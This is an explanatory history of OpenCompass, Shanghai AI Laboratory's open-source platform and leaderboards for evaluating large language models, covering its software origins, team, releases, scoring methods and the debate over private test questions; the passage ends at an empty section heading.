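# The History of OpenCompass, Shanghai AI Laboratory's Platform for Evaluating Large Models

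## What is OpenCompass, and who built it?

OpenCompass is an open-source platform for testing large AI models, chiefly language models. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in China, released it in mid-2023 and has maintained it since. Its Chinese name is Sinan (司南), after an ancient Chinese compass. The core of the platform is a free program that runs a model on test questions, collects the answers and computes a score. By late 2026, the developers listed more than 100 supported question sets in the software's introductory README file, as well as models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and other companies. The team also publishes rankings of models and a catalogue of tests. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the team says it aims to provide software libraries that make evaluation easier, "convincing leaderboards", tools for testing particular abilities, and solid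 benchmarks for research.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai's acting mayor, Gong Zheng, unveiled Shanghai AI Laboratory on 11 July 2020, as the city's World Artificial Intelligence Conference closed, according to *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC* (He, 2020) in China Daily. The laboratory describes itself as a "national-level new-type research institute". MERICS, a China research institute in Berlin, places it in its *Profile* of the laboratory among China's "New R&D Institutes", state-backed laboratories that do much of the advanced AI work that large technology companies do in the United States. Zhou Bowen, a former chief scientist of IBM's Watson Group, has headed it since July 2024. *Shanghai AI Lab launches summer recruitment for global research talent* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) lists its fields as large models, embodied intelligence (AI that acts through robots),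 trustworthy AI, AI for science, and AI systems and data. Several of these fields involve testing. MERICS notes that the laboratory has published safety benchmarks for language models and leads Chinese work on technical standards for them.

The laboratory develops models as well as ranking them. It released the language model InternLM on 7 June 2023, and a successor, InternLM2, the following January. Its partners on InternLM2 were the AI company SenseTime, the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Fudan University, according to Liu (2024), in *SenseTime, Shanghai AI Lab Debut New-Generation LLM*. The range has since grown under the shorter name Intern. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Intern Large Models* lists InternVL, which handles images as well as text, and Intern-S1, a model for scientific work. A one-trillion-parameter version of Intern-S1 came out on 4 February 2026, according to the Shanghai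 Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). By September, developers could download two newer models, Intern-S2 and Atria Dawn Preview, from China's national supercomputing network, according to Zhao (2026), in *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区*.

### The terms of evaluation

The name OpenCompass covers an evaluation toolkit, a set of leaderboards and some benchmarks made by the OpenCompass team, which is one reason accounts of it can be confusing. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. An evaluation toolkit is software that runs models on benchmarks and computes their scores, and a leaderboard is a published ranking of models by benchmark score.

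The models under test are either base models, which have learned only to continue text, or chat models, which are base models trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenCompass*, the team's paper on the platform, that this difference affects how a toolkit gets an answer from a model. For a base model, the software usually attaches each candidate answer to the question in turn and measures the perplexity of the result, meaning how improbable the text is according to the model. The candidate with the lowest perplexity counts as the model's choice. A chat model writes a reply, and the software then has to find the answer in it.

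Objective evaluation means scoring a model's answers against known correct answers. For example, each question in the HellaSwag benchmark describes a situation and offers four possible outcomes, one of them marked correct. The model's score is the share of questions for which it picks the marked outcome.

Subjective evaluation means scoring open-ended answers by judgement. In one example from OpenCompass' *Subjective Evaluation Guidance*, the model acts as an email assistant and writes to the user's academic supervisor to request a research meeting at three o'clock next Wednesday. The email should be polite and about 200 Chinese characters long. No answer key can determine which email is best, and human raters are expensive, so the toolkit uses a judge model, a language model such as GPT-4 that grades other models' answers. The judge model either compares two models' emails and picks the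 better one, or scores a single email.

An evaluation that uses a judge model can still be objective. Cao and colleagues also use judge models on questions with a correct answer, when the reply is too complicated for a simple matching rule.

### Why scores were hard to compare

A benchmark usually comes with its own prompts, data format and code for extracting the answer from the model's reply. Cao and colleagues trace the difficulty to these differences. Some benchmarks search the reply for a pattern of characters, some measure how many words it shares with a reference text, and others use a judge model. Results also change with the wording of the prompt.

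Two laboratories can publish quite different scores for the same model on the same multiple-choice questions if they test it differently. One might show the model five solved examples first, while the other shows none. One might accept only a reply that begins with the letter B, while the other also accepts "the answer is B". A reader could not tell how much of the gap came from the testing. The team estimates that a full assessment takes dozens or even hundreds of benchmarks, so these discrepancies accumulate.

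That account dates from May 2026, three years after the release, and a team may well describe its motives more neatly in retrospect. But researchers at the same laboratory made a narrower version of the complaint before OpenCompass existed. In March 2023, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) objected in *OpenICL* that methods of prompting models with examples were implemented in separate pieces of software, and that their inventors had tested them on different models and tasks, which made the methods hard to compare systematically.

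OpenCompass addresses this by recording the choices behind each evaluation in a common format, so that others can repeat them. For each dataset, a configuration file specifies which fields hold the question and the answer, how to build the prompt and obtain a response, and how to clean up and score that response. A benchmark can still have more than one score because, as the OpenCompass documentation acknowledges, the same raw questions can have several configurations, with different prompts, numbers of examples or scoring methods. The developers add that the versions of the model and the data, the surrounding software, random settings and the choice of judge model all affect results, and that a final score alone is not a sufficient record.

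### The code's ancestors: OpenICL and MMEngine

OpenICL takes its name from in-context learning, the practice of putting a few solved examples into a model's prompt so that it can do a new task without any change to its parameters. The framework of Wu and colleagues divides the job into steps:

- A component called the Retriever selects the examples. It can pick them at random, by their similarity to the question, or by a measure of the model's confidence.
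- A prompt template joins the examples and the question into one text.
- The Inferencer runs the model on that text and obtains a prediction. It can compare the probabilities of the words that stand for each answer, compare the perplexities of the completed texts, or turn the calculation round and ask how probable the question is given each answer.

The developers tested OpenICL on sentiment classification, commonsense reasoning, arithmetic, German-to-English translation and summarisation, using models from the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo to a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They built it mainly for research on in-context learning and called its usefulness for evaluating language models a side-product.

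OpenCompass made that side-product its main purpose. Its developers acknowledge in the README that they took and modified some of OpenICL's code, and that some datasets and prompts came from two other open-source projects, chain-of-thought-hub and instruct-eval. The inheritance from OpenICL was still visible in 2026, when Cao and colleagues described a Retriever, a prompt template and an Inferencer. The software's two basic jobs are called OpenICLInferTask and OpenICLEvalTask. Zhiyong Wu, the corresponding author of the OpenICL paper, is also an author of the 2026 paper.

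MMEngine came from a different part of the laboratory. It is the foundation library of OpenMMLab, a collection of open-source computer vision tools that the laboratory had released by November 2021, according to SenseTime (2021). Programmers use MMEngine to train deep-learning models. OpenCompass took its code for querying models from OpenICL, but borrowed MMEngine's system for describing experiments. A user writes a short Python file that names the models and datasets. According to the OpenCompass documentation, a function called read_base() then pulls in ready-made descriptions from the project's collection. If the collection already covers the benchmarks, someone testing a new model on twenty of them has to describe only the model.

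### The team

The project's earliest citation format, from 2023, credits only "OpenCompass Contributors". The clearest statement of who ran it is on the personal homepage of Songyang Zhang, a researcher at the laboratory who finished a doctorate in computer science in 2022. In the April 2024 version, Zhang described leading a team for language and multimodal models that "develops and maintains" OpenCompass. Zhang named Dahua Lin as supervisor and Kai Chen as a collaborator.

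Zhang also belonged to OpenMMLab, and the same team maintained MMPreTrain, one of its toolboxes. That probably explains the choice of MMEngine better than a technical comparison would. The group also had ties to the laboratory's model-building. Liu reported that Lin was one of the scientists who presented InternLM2 to the press in January 2024. Zhang's GitHub profile, tonysy, displays InternLM beside OpenCompass.

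Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes open-source software, counted 1,279 commits (recorded changes to the code) to OpenCompass from 209 contributors by the end of October 2026. An account named Myhs_phz made the most, with 138, followed by Fengzhe Zhou with 112 and Linchen Xiao with 110. Songyang Zhang and an account named bittersweet1999 made 82 each, and Tong Gao made 60. Together, these six made 584 commits, or about 46% of the total. These counts are a rough guide to who did the work, since a commit may correct one letter or add a whole benchmark, and they barely reflect design, supervision or the running of leaderboards.

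The May 2026 paper, bylined "OpenCompass Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory", is the first of these records to give a full set of names for the project. It lists 30 authors alphabetically by surname, so the order does not show who led the work. Thirteen of them also appear by full name among the 30 most active code contributors in Ecosyste.ms's count: Haodong Duan, Tong Gao, Mo Li, Junnan Liu, Yuan Liu, Han Lyu, Zerun Ma, Yu Sun, Linchen Xiao, Yike Yuan, Songyang Zhang, Fengzhe Zhou and Dongsheng Zhu. The other 17 are Maosong Cao, Kai Chen, Yixiao Fang, Zhiwei Fei, Jiaye Ge, Hongwei Liu, Chengqi Lyu, Ningsheng Ma, Zhiyong Wu, Zhuozhi Xiong, Jun Xu, Haochen Ye, Zhaohui Yu, Yufeng Zhao, Peiheng Zhou, Lin Zhu and Jingming Zhuo, some of whom may have contributed code under account names. Dahua Lin is not among the authors, and neither is Guangtao Zhai, whom a Chinese journalist had presented as the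 team's leader the year before.

### Guangtao Zhai and human-centred evaluation

That description comes from an article by Wen (2025) for the Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart (机器之心), which a telecommunications forum reposted on 16 July 2025. Wen introduces Zhai as a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University with a second appointment at the laboratory, and writes that Zhai led the OpenCompass team in proposing a new evaluation framework.

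Other records confirm most of this. Shanghai Jiao Tong University lists Zhai as a serving professor, and an older profile on its site gives his fields as multimedia signal processing and visual quality assessment. *Large multimodal models evaluation*, by Zicheng Zhang, Wang and colleagues, lists Zhai as corresponding author, affiliated with the laboratory, and Songyang Zhang and Haodong Duan as co-authors. However, only Wen's article says that Zhai leads OpenCompass. No public record gives a starting date for the role or says that Zhai took over from anyone, and a professor with a joint appointment could direct a research programme while Zhang kept running the software team.

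According to Wen, Zhai argues that scores keep rising, yet it is hard to say what the gains are worth to an ordinary person. One cause is contamination, because benchmark questions are mostly public and, Zhai says, large companies almost routinely put similar material into their training data. Another is the habit of dividing intelligence into separate skills. Zhai compares a model's abilities to a sponge full of small holes. A test may hit a hole that a better prompt would fill, and the tester cannot easily tell this from a real limit. In robotics, test results can differ greatly from performance in real use. By Zhai's figures, a robot arm that picks up a drinks can almost every time in simulation may succeed less than 5% of the time in a real room.

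Zhai would instead measure how much a model improves people's efficiency and experience in doing a task. The approach follows video engineering, where picture quality improved over two decades because engineers targeted viewers' experience. The framework has three parts. Information quality covers accuracy, depth and trustworthy sourcing. Problem-solving ability covers the model's decisions at each step of a complete task. Interaction experience, which conventional tests leave out, is whether working with the model feels smooth and efficient.

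Personal impressions vary and are hard to reproduce, so Zhai proposes recruiting a representative group, scientists for a research tool or pupils for a school one, and using the average or spread of their responses. This addresses random disagreement but not errors that the whole group shares. Viewers can see that a picture is blurred, but pupils may not notice that a fluent explanation is wrong, so someone who knows the answer still needs to check the accuracy part of the framework.

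The team also had practical plans, which it called EDGE, for "Evolving, Dynamic, Granular, Ecosystem". It planned tests that grow harder, question types that change, detailed diagnosis, and shared development by the research community. To guard against contamination, it had built a private bank of more than 100,000 questions. It might publish, for instance, 500 of them each quarter, a rate at which the bank would last about fifty years.

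The most ambitious plan was to join evaluation to training. The team had trained a judge model on feedback from human users, and this model could then guide the training of new models towards answers that people prefer. Zhai regards evaluation separate from training as worthless. But a model trained using a particular judge model will tend to score well with that judge whether or not it has become more useful, and Zhai finds a similar fault in public benchmarks. A separate judge model or a new panel of users would be needed to test whether the model had become more useful.

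## What was released in 2023, and who used it?

Shanghai AI Laboratory released OpenCompass in July 2023, but the exact day is uncertain. Its code repository on GitHub dates from 15 June, according to Ecosyste.ms. That was eight days after the laboratory released InternLM. Developers often keep a repository private for weeks, so the 15 June date shows only that work was under way.

*Quick Start*, the introductory guide in OpenCompass's documentation, reproduces a line from a test run on the evening of 12 July, so the software worked by then, though perhaps only inside the laboratory. In an article for the news service Yicai, *China-Developed Large AI Models Are Still Weak in Complex Reasoning*, Liu (2024) puts the launch in July. The project was almost certainly public by 27 July, when the oldest entry in its news log announced support for CMMLU, a benchmark of knowledge in Chinese, and invited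 contributions of more datasets.

The first numbered version, 0.1.0, had a one-line description, "First release with some datasets." An undated copy of the release notes appears on *Internlm*, a page from Safety, a company that checks Python software for security flaws. The notes list 13 datasets and collections, including MMLU, the Chinese examination benchmark C-Eval and the programming test MBPP. Version 0.1.1 added ten more, including CMMLU, so it probably came out around 27 July, with 0.1.0 somewhat earlier.

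OpenCompass's code was first hosted under InternLM's GitHub account. Links in the release notes that Safety copied lead to that account up to version 0.1.3 and to a separate account, open-compass, from version 0.1.4. The move took place in late August or early September. OpenCompass thus began as a tool of one model family, although it was meant to test all developers' models. After the move, a September announcement on the model-sharing site ModelScope still described it as the evaluation part of InternLM's toolset, alongside WanJuan for training data, XTuner for fine-tuning and LMDeploy for running finished models.

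By late August, the OpenCompass README listed support for more than 20 models and more than 50 datasets, with about 300,000 questions. The team sorted the datasets into language, knowledge, reasoning, examinations and understanding. Reasoning included school mathematics and writing computer code. Anyone could download most of the models, such as LLaMA, Falcon, Baichuan and ChatGLM2. Among commercial models, OpenCompass supported OpenAI's, and the team promised support for Anthropic's Claude and Google's PaLM.

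### How an evaluation runs

The team's 2026 paper, *OpenCompass*, describes the software most fully, but the main steps were already in place in 2023. To compare three models on four benchmarks, for example, a user first writes a configuration, which can be a Python file or a single command. The August 2023 README gave a one-line command that tested LLaMA-7B on MMLU and C-Eval.

The software then pairs every model with every benchmark, so three models and four benchmarks make 12 pairs. A component called the Partitioner divides these pairs into tasks that can run independently. It can divide them by the number of available workers, by the size of the dataset or into equal parts. If one benchmark has 10,000 questions and the user limits each task to 2,000, that benchmark becomes five tasks for each model. If the other three benchmarks stay whole, each model has eight tasks and the whole job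 has 24. Smaller tasks spread the work more evenly, but each one has to load the model again, which can cancel the gain.

Next, a component called the Runner sends the tasks to a single machine or a computing cluster. If each task needs one graphics processor and eight are free, eight tasks start at once and the other 16 wait. The Runner also keeps logs and can retry tasks that fail. Users still need to watch for warnings, because the progress bar counts a failed task as completed.

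During inference, each task loads its model, turns the questions into prompts and saves the model's answers. The software then creates scoring tasks, which load the saved answers and the correct ones, put both into a standard format and compute the scores. The Summarizer collects the scores in a table. It can also average the scores for the parts of a large benchmark, such as the subjects of MMLU.

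Keeping inference separate from scoring is useful because running the models usually takes the most computation. A user who finds a mistake in a scoring rule can correct it and rescore the saved answers without running the models again. The software keeps each experiment's configuration, answers, scores and logs in one folder, so a colleague who doubts a score can look up what the model wrote.

The August README already listed task division, distributed evaluation and configuration files that record each experiment. Release notes from the same weeks mention tasks, a local runner and a summarizer. Scoring has changed more since then. Version 0.1.5 first added support for subjective evaluation, and none of the notes up to 0.1.6 mention the "cascade evaluator" that the 2026 paper describes. This evaluator applies a matching rule, then sends the answers marked wrong to a judge model. In a variant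 that uses more computation, the rule and the judge model both check every answer, and approval from either is enough. Both variants can accept a correct answer that the rule failed to recognise, but they cannot catch a wrong answer that the rule accepted.

### Two ways of answering a multiple-choice question

For base models, the software usually compares perplexities. It divides a text into *N* tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up the probability *p* that the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. The perplexity of the text is then

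$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\ldots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where *w*ᵢ is the *i*-th token.

For example, a question might ask which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis, with the options oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide and hydrogen. The software builds four texts, each with a different answer attached. If their perplexities are 8.1, 9.4, 5.2 and 9.9, it records carbon dioxide, which has the lowest. This method suits base models because the model doesn't have to write anything. However, it requires the model's probabilities, and companies that sell access to a model often return only its text.

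Extracting an option from a chat model's written reply is closer to ordinary use, but the extraction can fail. If a model correctly replies "A plant absorbs carbon dioxide, so the answer is C," a crude rule that takes the first capital letter from A to D would record A and mark the reply wrong.

The team spent part of its first months repairing such rules. According to OpenCompass' *Releases*, version 0.1.2 changed the extraction code "to get first option more accurately", and version 0.1.3 allowed a model to have its own clean-up rule, which the developers used for Claude. A special rule can prevent a model from losing marks for an unusual style of reply, but scores then depend partly on how much care the developers took with each model.

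The sample results in the *Quick Start* guide illustrate the difference, although they come from two different benchmarks. OPT-125M, a very small base model, scored 12.44% by generation on SIQA, a test of social reasoning with three options per question, where random guessing would yield about 33%. By perplexity, it scored 49.82% on Winograd, which asks which of two things a pronoun refers to, so it did no better than random guessing. The SIQA score is so far below chance that the model probably often failed to write a recognisable option. Someone who saw only that score could mistake a formatting problem for a lack of social understanding.

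The OpenCompass results table has one column for the evaluation method, marked "gen" or "ppl", and another with a short code for the version of the dataset's configuration, so two people who get different scores can at least check whether they used the same method and configuration.

### The 0.1 releases

New versions came quickly, and the table lists the main ones. Only the date of 0.1.8 comes directly from the news log. The other dates are estimates based on matching features in the release notes to dated entries in the log.

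| Version | Date in 2023 | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1.0 | July | 13 datasets and collections |
| 0.1.1 | Around 27 July | Ten more, including CMMLU and TriviaQA |
| 0.1.2 | Around 11 August | Leaderboard results for GPT-4 and LLaMA-2; first image-and-text test |
| 0.1.3 | Second half of August | Claude; tests with long texts; more image-and-text benchmarks |
| 0.1.4 | Around 8 September | Qwen, Baichuan 2 and Code Llama |
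| 0.1.5 | September to November | First support for subjective evaluation; mathematics problems solved with tools |
| 0.1.6 | September to November | The legal benchmark LawBench; several language tests from the GLUE collection |
| 0.1.8 | 13 November | Use of benchmarks without an internet connection |

Image-and-text evaluation expanded fastest in August. Version 0.1.2 supported MMBench, a benchmark of questions about pictures. By 18 August, the log also listed SEED-Bench, the image-captioning sets COCO Caption and Flickr30K, and ScienceQA, among others. The team said a leaderboard for these tests was coming.

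The developers also worked on speed. From 10 August, OpenCompass could run models through LMDeploy, the laboratory's software for faster inference, and in November an outside programmer added support for a similar program, LightLLM. Version 0.1.8 made OpenCompass easier to use on closed networks, but the team told users to download all the datasets again to ensure accurate results, so scores from October and December might be based on different data.

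Other people contributed code almost from the start. The release notes for versions 0.1.2 to 0.1.6 list 17 first-time contributors, excluding an automated account. Some were close to the project. Yixiao Fang later co-wrote the 2026 paper, and the account lvhan028 belonged to a developer of LMDeploy. Others added a single benchmark or fixed a bug they had run into.

### The leaderboard and its first users

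The team also published a leaderboard alongside the software. It added GPT-4 on 5 August. Qwen-7B, from Alibaba, and XVERSE-13B, from the Chinese company XVERSE, followed on 10 August. From 11 August, visitors could compare models of their choice side by side. Developers could apply to have a model added by emailing a link to its files or giving the team access through an API, an interface that lets one program send questions to another over the internet.

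The set of tests was also changing. On 9 August, the team added results from CMMLU, TyDiQA, SQuAD 2.0 and DROP. New tests can change a model's average score, and therefore its rank, even when the model stays the same. A ranking from that summer is hard to interpret without knowing which datasets it included.

Baichuan 2, TigerBot-2 and Vicuna 1.5 were added on 8 September 2023, Microsoft's small Phi-1.5 model on 19 September, and the laboratory's own InternLM-20B on 20 September. On 26 September, the team added more Qwen results and described Qwen as "one of the best-performing open-source models currently available". This was generous towards a competitor of InternLM, but a single remark is weak evidence of impartiality. The public configurations were a better safeguard, because an outsider with enough computing power could rerun the tests on any model whose files were available.

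The laboratory was an early user. On the model card for InternLM-7B, the InternLM team gave OpenCompass scores for five kinds of ability and referred readers to the leaderboard for more. The first outside adopters in the news log are two Chinese model developers, the TigerBot team (25 August) and the Baichuan 2 team (6 September). The log records that both used OpenCompass to evaluate their models "systematically", but not which tests they ran or whether they also used other software. Both had a practical reason to choose it, because testing a model with the same toolkit as the leaderboard let them estimate its rank before it appeared there.

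Commercial Chinese models were harder to include because their developers did not publish the model files and each company had its own API. On 6 November, the team announced support for models from Zhipu, MiniMax and iFlytek, and on 22 November it added models from Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and 360. This made it much easier to compare China's commercial chatbots with GPT-4. Results for these models were harder to repeat, though, since a company can change the model behind its API without telling anyone.

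In December, OpenCompass became the evaluation tool for LLaMA2-Accessory, a separate toolkit for developing language models. According to LLaMA2-Accessory's *Evaluation*, its users could keep the same dataset configurations as other OpenCompass users and change only the model configuration. Because OpenCompass separated models from datasets, the toolkit's developers didn't have to write their own version of every benchmark.

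### Meta's recommendation

The best-known mention of OpenCompass is in Meta's *Validation*, a guide for people who fine-tune its Llama models. The guide names four projects with ready-made tests: LM Evaluation Harness, HELM, BIG-bench and OpenCompass. Meta suggests using such tools to check whether fine-tuning has made a model worse at things it could do before.

The guide is undated, but Meta must have named OpenCompass by 31 January 2024, when Liu reported that it was one of four evaluation tools Meta recommended and the only one from a Chinese firm. Shanghai AI Laboratory is more precisely a state-backed institute, but the other three tools do come from outside China: LM Evaluation Harness from the research group EleutherAI, HELM from Stanford University, and BIG-bench from a large collaboration led by Google.

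OpenCompass also used the word "recommended" in a notice on its project page, which was still there in 2026. Meta's wording is more modest. It lists the four tools as examples, without ranking them or explaining the choice, and describes only LM Evaluation Harness as built into its own fine-tuning software. The mention shows that Meta considered OpenCompass a reasonable option for Llama users, but not how many of them chose it.

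## What changed with OpenCompass 2.0 in January 2024?

On 30 January 2024, Shanghai AI Laboratory relaunched the project as OpenCompass 2.0 and published a new ranking of language models. The team had earlier planned an annual leaderboard covering both open and commercial models, but by early January it seems to have chosen a more frequent schedule. According to the OpenCompass release notes, Songyang Zhang updated the introduction to "CompassBench-2024-Q1" at that time. CompassBench is the benchmark the team built for its official leaderboard, and "Q1" refers to the first quarter of the year.

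### Three parts and a separate version number

The team now divided its work into three parts, according to the OpenCompass README from early 2024:

- CompassKit is the software, a set of toolkits for testing language models and models that also take images.
- CompassHub is a catalogue of benchmarks. Researchers can browse it and submit benchmarks of their own.
- CompassRank is the set of leaderboards, which use both public benchmarks and proprietary ones.

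The proprietary benchmarks made the official ranking harder to check. In early February, the team released 72 datasets for download with the note "Dataset used in OpenCompass 2.0 leaderboard is NOT included in this collection."

The toolkit changed more gradually. The README listed more than 70 datasets with about 400,000 questions, up from 50 datasets and 300,000 questions the previous August. Long texts, safety and code now had their own categories. The to-do list included leaderboards for long texts and coding, tests of resistance to attacks, and a site called CompassArena.

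The "2.0" refers to the whole programme. The software package kept its own numbering and was probably at version 0.2.1 on the day of the relaunch. The dates in this table are estimates based on dated entries in the release notes and the news log.

| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1.9 | Late 2023 | Models from Moonshot and SenseTime; repeated questions with reordered options |
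| 0.2.0 | December 2023 | Checks for test questions in training data |
| 0.2.1 | January 2024 | The science benchmark GPQA; a search for facts hidden in long texts |
| 0.2.2 | February 2024 | The tool-use benchmark T-Eval; code for CompassArena |
| 0.2.3 | March 2024 | The financial benchmark OpenFinData; Google's Gemini |
| 0.2.4 | March or April 2024 | The programming benchmarks APPS and TACO |

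Version 0.4.1 followed on 4 March 2025, according to a copy of the OpenCompass release page. By November 2026, OpenCompass had reached version 0.5.5 on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. The package description still mentioned CompassHub and CompassRank, but no longer used the name CompassKit.

### The first ranking

GPT-4 Turbo led the January 2024 ranking with 61.8 points out of 100, Liu reported. Zhipu AI's GLM-4, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and Baidu's Ernie Bot 4.0 came just behind. The laboratory pointed out that even the leader had barely passed, and that it had not yet tested every developer's models.

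Kai Chen, a scientist at the laboratory, warned that a small gap in total score did not mean equal ability. The Chinese models were close to GPT-4 Turbo in knowledge and language but still had a long way to go in reasoning. Chen's colleague Dahua Lin said that a chatbot that talks nonsense in casual conversation does little harm, but a company cannot use a model that makes mistakes when it analyses financial statements. Liu gave no scores for the separate abilities, so the size of the reasoning gap is unclear.

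### Why the May 2024 scores were lower

In May, Alibaba Cloud announced that its new model, Tongyi Qianwen 2.5, had matched GPT-4 Turbo on OpenCompass. Both models scored 50, according to *Alibaba Cloud Upgrades Tongyi Qianwen to Take on GPT-4 Turbo* (Chen, 2024). Alibaba also said the model was 16% better at logical reasoning and 10% better at coding than version 2.1.

GPT-4 Turbo scored almost 12 points lower in the later ranking than in January, and Alibaba's best model also scored lower. It is much more likely that the test changed than that both models got worse. The team may have replaced the questions, made them harder or weighted the abilities differently, and OpenAI also offered more than one version of GPT-4 Turbo. Published accounts of the two rankings don't explain the difference, so the 50 and the 61.8 should not be compared. The tie in May is more informative, assuming both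 models took the same test, though Kai Chen's warning about totals also applies to it.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct took first place outright that September, ahead of Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen 2.5 tops OpenCompass LLM Leaderboard in its September update*. It scored 74.2 in coding and 77 in mathematics. Alibaba also said the OpenCompass team had called it the first open-source model to top the ranking.

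### The published rules of CompassBench

From July 2024, the team published the official leaderboard's evaluation settings and some sample questions. The August edition tested seven abilities, according to OpenCompass' introduction to the benchmark, *CompassBench 介绍*.

| Ability | Tasks | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Extracting information, summarising, conversation, writing | Judge model |
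| Reasoning | Logic, common sense, reading tables | Judge model |
| Knowledge | Science, engineering, humanities and social sciences | Known answers |
| Mathematics | Calculation, high-school and university problems | Known answers |
| Code | Writing, completing and restructuring programs | Both methods |
| Instruction following | Complex instructions in a range of tasks | Judge model |
| Agents | Using tools and running code to solve problems | Known answers |

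For questions with known answers, the prompt contained no solved examples, required step-by-step reasoning, and specified a format for the answer. If the software could not find an answer in the reply, it counted the reply as wrong.

For open-ended questions, a judge model compared each reply with a reference reply, using a checklist for that question. It had to write an analysis before choosing one of five verdicts, which ranged from the first reply being much better to the second being much better, and was instructed to declare ties sparingly. Scores for reasoning, the ability that had worried Kai Chen, therefore depended on a judge model's verdicts in this edition.

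The real mathematics and agent questions differed from the samples, though they were similar in type. Developers could use the samples to practise the format and study the scoring, but not to reproduce the official result.

### The January 2026 edition

The official leaderboard still existed two years after the relaunch. A Chinese technology site reposted 司南's article on the January 2026 results, *Gemini-3-Pro-Preview登顶,大模型迈入Agent元年* (2026). Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Preview came first among 26 models, and the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-Max were in the top ten. The team also reported that leading Chinese models had overtaken GPT-5.2 on several measures of tool use.

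The team said it would update the ranking every three months. The previous edition, from October 2025, had reduced the seven abilities to six by dropping instruction following as a separate category, and had replaced agents with tool use.

The team kept the questions private and added new ones from recent programming contests, difficult academic problems and CompassArena users. An arena is a site where people ask models their own questions, usually two unnamed models at a time, and vote for the better answer. These questions are closer to everyday use than exam problems are, although arena visitors may not be typical users.

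The team ran each model through the whole test four times and averaged the results. A model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. If the attempts are independent, averaging four of them halves the typical random error, because that error shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts. Averaging doesn't correct mistakes in the answer key or bias in a judge model.

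The total gives mathematics and tool use twice the weight of the other abilities:

$$\text{Total} = \frac{\text{language} + \text{reasoning} + \text{knowledge} + \text{code} + 2 \times \text{mathematics} + 2 \times \text{tool use}}{8}$$

Here are two imaginary models with invented scores:

| Ability | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 1/8 | 70 | 82 |
| Reasoning | 1/8 | 70 | 52 |
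| Knowledge | 1/8 | 66 | 80 |
| Code | 1/8 | 66 | 58 |
| Mathematics | 2/8 | 60 | 60 |
| Tool use | 2/8 | 58 | 58 |
| **Total** | | **63.5** | **63.5** |

Model A's first four scores add up to 272. Doubling its mathematics and tool-use scores gives 120 and 116, for a sum of 508, and dividing by eight gives an overall score of 63.5. Model B has the same overall score even though it is 18 points worse at reasoning, which is the problem Kai Chen described in 2024. Because of the weights, eight more points in mathematics would raise either model's overall score by two points, while eight more in language would raise it by one.

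The team published a few questions with the results, including one on the probability that five cards from an ordinary pack include more suits than ranks. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview correctly counted 69,576 such hands out of 2,598,960, or about 2.7%. Ring-1T, an open model, answered about 6.6%. One of its mistakes was double-counting the hands with four cards of one rank. It multiplied the 13 choices for that rank by the 12 for the fifth card's rank, which already covers every case, and then doubled the result.

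The team bought access to commercial models on the open market, which makes it harder for a company to supply a version prepared for the test. However, it acknowledged that unstable connections and filters for sensitive words might have left some questions unanswered. Filtering could therefore partly explain a low score, especially if the team still counted missing answers as wrong.

Developers could still apply by email, but only if their model was open or publicly available through an API. The team published results by default, so developers could not assume a poor score would stay private.

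### The academic leaderboard

OpenCompass also runs an academic leaderboard, which uses only public benchmarks. The team's May 2026 paper, *OpenCompass*, reproduces its scores for 52 models on six of them:

- IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very difficult questions from experts in many subjects
- GPQA Diamond, which covers advanced science
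- AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition
- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU
- LiveCodeBench, which takes problems from programming contests

The overall score is a plain average, so each benchmark counts for one sixth. These are the top three models:

| Benchmark | Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | GLM-5-FP8 | GPT-5 (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 92.79 | 93.16 | 94.64 |
| HLE | 37.98 | 28.13 | 28.51 |
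| GPQA Diamond | 91.54 | 85.35 | 86.36 |
| AIME 2025 | 93.44 | 95.83 | 94.06 |
| MMLU-Pro | 89.31 | 85.23 | 86.21 |
| LiveCodeBench | 82.86 | 86.19 | 83.24 |
| **Average** | **81.32** | **78.98** | **78.84** |

GPT-5 beat GLM-5 on four of the six benchmarks but ranked below it because GLM-5 had a larger lead in programming and mathematics. Their averages differed by only 0.14 points, so their order means little.

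The OpenCompass documentation explains how to reproduce the academic scores, so anyone with enough computing power or money for API access can check them. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview led both the academic table and the January 2026 edition of the official ranking. This agreement is some reassurance about the official ranking's private questions, at least for first place.

### Secret or public questions

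The team has good reason to keep some questions secret. Public questions can end up in training data, and private ones avoid much of this problem. OpenCompass added a tool for detecting such contamination in version 0.2.0 and applied it to MMLU, HellaSwag and the science benchmark ARC in version 0.2.1.

The questions don't stay completely private, though. To test a commercial model, the team has to send them to the company's servers, and the company could keep a copy. Questions from CompassArena were already sent to the models that answered them there. Replacing questions regularly limits the effect of any leak, but it makes scores from different editions hard to compare. GPT-4 Turbo's apparent fall in May 2024 may be an example.

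Secrecy also prevents outsiders from repeating the test, finding errors in the answer key or judging whether the questions happen to suit one developer's models. They can use the published rules and samples to learn about the method, such as whether a judge model graded the answers, but not to confirm that a particular score is right.

### Ranking its own rivals

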